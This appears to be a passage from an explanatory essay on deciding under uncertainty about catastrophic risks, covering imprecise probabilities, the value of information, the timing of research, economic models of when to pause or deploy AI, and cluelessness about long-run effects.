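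Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, replies that a person can keep the range of probabilities and still think ahead. They should accept the first bet because they might refuse the second, and accepting the first ensures that they don't refuse both. Sud then constructs a harder series of bets and concludes that his rule works only in a limited set of cases. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

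Unlike the person in the puzzle, governments can partly solve this problem, because they can approve a programme covering several years and make it hard to abandon. They can then reject any programme that is worse than another under every model, even if each of its steps would be acceptable on its own.

### Learning more before choosing

A decision-maker can also try to reduce the uncertainty. If each model has a 50% chance of being right, X is slightly better than Y, with an expected reduction of 2.75 points against 2.5. If the government could find out which model was right before choosing, it would choose X under model 1 and Y under model 2, for an average reduction of 3.75 points, which is one point more than if it chose X without knowing.

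A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would raise the average to 3.3 points. If waiting for the study would reduce the benefit of both measures by more than a sixth, the government should choose X now.

Information is worth nothing if it could not change the decision. An official who is 90% confident in model 1 would still be 69% confident in it if the same study pointed to model 2. That is well above the 44% threshold for choosing X, so the official would choose X anyway and should not pay for the study.

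It can also be better to delay a decision that cannot be reversed, even if the delay reduces the benefit. For example, a company cannot take back an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, once it has published them. Suppose, with invented figures, that publication has an 80% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 20% chance of causing 30 units of harm. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 2 units, which is better than never publishing. If a year of testing would show whether publication would be beneficial or harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 1 unit, the company could wait and publish only if it would be beneficial. Waiting would then have an expected value of 80% of 9, or 7.2 units.

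Waiting can sometimes be the irreversible choice. X might work only if engineers build it into data centres that are already under construction, while Y could start at any time. Suppose that the government will know next year which model is right, and that switching from X to Y then would cost 0.5 points. Starting with X now gives a reduction of 5 points under model 1 and 2 points under model 2. Because X can't be started later but Y can, the probability of model 1 above which X is the better first choice falls from 44% to 17%.

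This calculation assumes that the government will switch if the evidence favours model 2. If contractors and officials would defend X regardless, the option to switch has no value and the threshold is 44% again.

### When to start work on a risk

Similar considerations apply to people deciding when to work on a risk. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes a problem he calls nearsightedness, which is that people who start earlier know less about what to do. A researcher might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI developers would have done the work anyway.

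Ord sets several reasons for early work against this:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is putting its resources into the wrong problem, an early correction saves more than a late one.
- **Self-improvement.** People who train early, or organisations that become more efficient early, benefit for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that have to follow one another, so adding more people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

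He guessed that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore advised putting more effort into general resources at first, such as money, influence and skilled supporters, and shifting towards specialised research as the danger approached. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract other researchers to it.

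The advice assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. Ord based this on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading researchers gave the same chance by 2050. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he now thinks AI that transforms society is likely to be about a decade away. On that estimate, a recruit who needed fifteen years to become useful would be ready too late, and much more of the specialised work should already be under way.

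Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when advanced AI will arrive, and that people should take this into account when dividing up the work. A large group can prepare for both an early and a late arrival, even though each person has to choose a project.

### When to proceed with AI and when to pause

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models the decision about AI itself. A society can use a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, another year of use is worthwhile as long as

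δ × v ≤ g

Jones compares the expected loss of life from AI with the gain in consumption. The comparison depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption per person. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, so at some point they should stop accepting the risk in exchange for more consumption.

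With growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the society in the model should keep using AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, as with logarithmic utility, the society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. With a higher but still standard degree of risk aversion, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

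At a yearly risk of 2%, the society should stop at once in both cases. At 1.5%, with logarithmic utility, it should stop after a little under seven years. A disagreement between 1% and 2% would be small compared with those among AI forecasters, yet it makes the difference between forty years of use and none. Jones says that he made both figures up. The model can't be used to determine what a government should do, but it shows that the decision depends heavily on the exact risk and on attitudes to extra wealth.

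In a second version, the extinction risk comes only once, when the society adopts AI. With the higher risk aversion, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% if it brings infinite consumption, because welfare has an upper limit. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would be 29%. Longer lives offset extinction risk more effectively than wealth does because their value does not shrink as people get richer.

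Both versions omit the possibility of making AI safer first. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include decisions to pause. According to a correction added in August 2025, an error in the code had affected the results on pauses, and under the new code a pause is best in some cases.

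A simpler rule for timing, which Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), is to delay as long as another year of safety work adds more to the chance of success than a year of other dangers takes away. Suppose that launching advanced AI now has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year of delay removes one percentage point. If other existential risks amount to 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 22 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%.

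Bostrom considers the interests of people now alive, so he also counts ordinary deaths. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which means a risk of death of about 2.5% a year. A year of research removes only one percentage point of risk, so under the simple rule it would now be best to launch immediately, 22 years earlier than when ordinary deaths are left out.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends, under many assumptions, reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. One of the models adds safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan in that model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. He stresses that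 the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may refuse to support a later pause when it is needed more. Research may move into military programmes. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Some of the disagreement is about whose interests count. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% risk of killing everyone is acceptable if the survivors of a successful launch can expect to live 1,400 years. Bostrom emphasises that he has set aside the aim of minimising existential risk, and that other factors would affect which timing is best overall.

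Including future generations usually favours caution, but not always. Jones finds that giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also lengthens lives, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would reject that, and he accepts that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

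The decision-maker may also have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept an even higher one. A developer's decision to launch is therefore weak evidence that the risk is acceptable to others.

### When estimates keep moving

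Estimates of AI risk can change several times a year, and a government that followed every change would keep abandoning half-finished programmes. Suppose that switching between X and Y wastes money and expertise equivalent to 0.3 points. A government that already funds Y should then switch to X only if the probability of model 1 rises above about 51%, and one that funds X should switch to Y only if that probability falls below about 38%. If the estimate moves back and forth between 40% and 50%, it repeatedly crosses the original threshold of 44%, but neither government should switch.

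Officials should require an even larger change in the estimate before switching if they expect it to move back soon, and a smaller one if the better measure will soon become impossible. They should set these margins in advance, because otherwise supporters of the current programme can always say that the latest change is too small to matter.

The government can also make it easier to shift resources from one risk to another by maintaining laboratories, trained analysts and reserve funds that serve several purposes. These may be less effective against any single risk than specialised equipment, so they are most valuable when the ranking of the risks is likely to change.

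### Effects that nobody can foresee

Every comparison so far counts only foreseen effects. Measure X might also change which companies survive, who holds power and how people use AI for centuries. If such effects could be worth 50 points in either direction, a foreseen difference of 2.5 points seems a poor guide to which measure is better. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

One reply is that the unforeseen effects cancel out. If good and bad ones are equally likely and equally large, their average is zero, so the choice depends only on the foreseen effects. This is convincing for effects without any pattern. A new law might delay a commuter, who then never meets the person they would have married, but this could happen whichever law the government passes.

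The assumption that unknown effects cancel out is less convincing when there are reasons on both sides and nobody knows how strong they are. A pause in AI development might give safety researchers time they need, or it might lead to the harms on Bostrom's list. These effects are very unlikely to be exactly equal.

Someone could represent this ignorance with a set of probabilities. If the unforeseen effects of choosing X over Y have an expected value anywhere from −20 to +20 points, neither X nor Y is better under every probability in the set. Some people conclude from such reasoning that impartial concern for everybody gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 forum post about Elga's article of the same name, sets this argument aside because it relies on inexact probabilities.

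Assigning exact probabilities restores a ranking but adds no evidence. Under model 1, X is 2.5 points better than Y on foreseen effects. Nobody could check a guess about the unforeseen effects, yet an official whose best guess was that they favored X by 1 point would choose X, and one whose best guess was that they favored Y by 3 points would choose Y.

Another reply is to set aside any effects whose direction nobody can judge, and decide based on the rest. Preventing a pandemic that would kill 800 million people is a strong reason to fund Y, whatever happens in the next thousand years. This is a sensible way to choose policies, but it doesn't compare all the consequences. It also weakens the usual case for prioritizing existential risks, which depends mostly on the value of the distant future.

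A government could instead favour measures that help later generations to correct its mistakes, such as research and institutions that can change course. This relies on the plausible belief that people with more knowledge and options will usually choose better. But such measures can also have unforeseen effects. Bostrom warns, for example, that the authorities a government creates to enforce a pause might push society towards totalitarianism.

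None of this is an argument for doing nothing, because inaction also has unforeseen effects. One of the mistakes listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.
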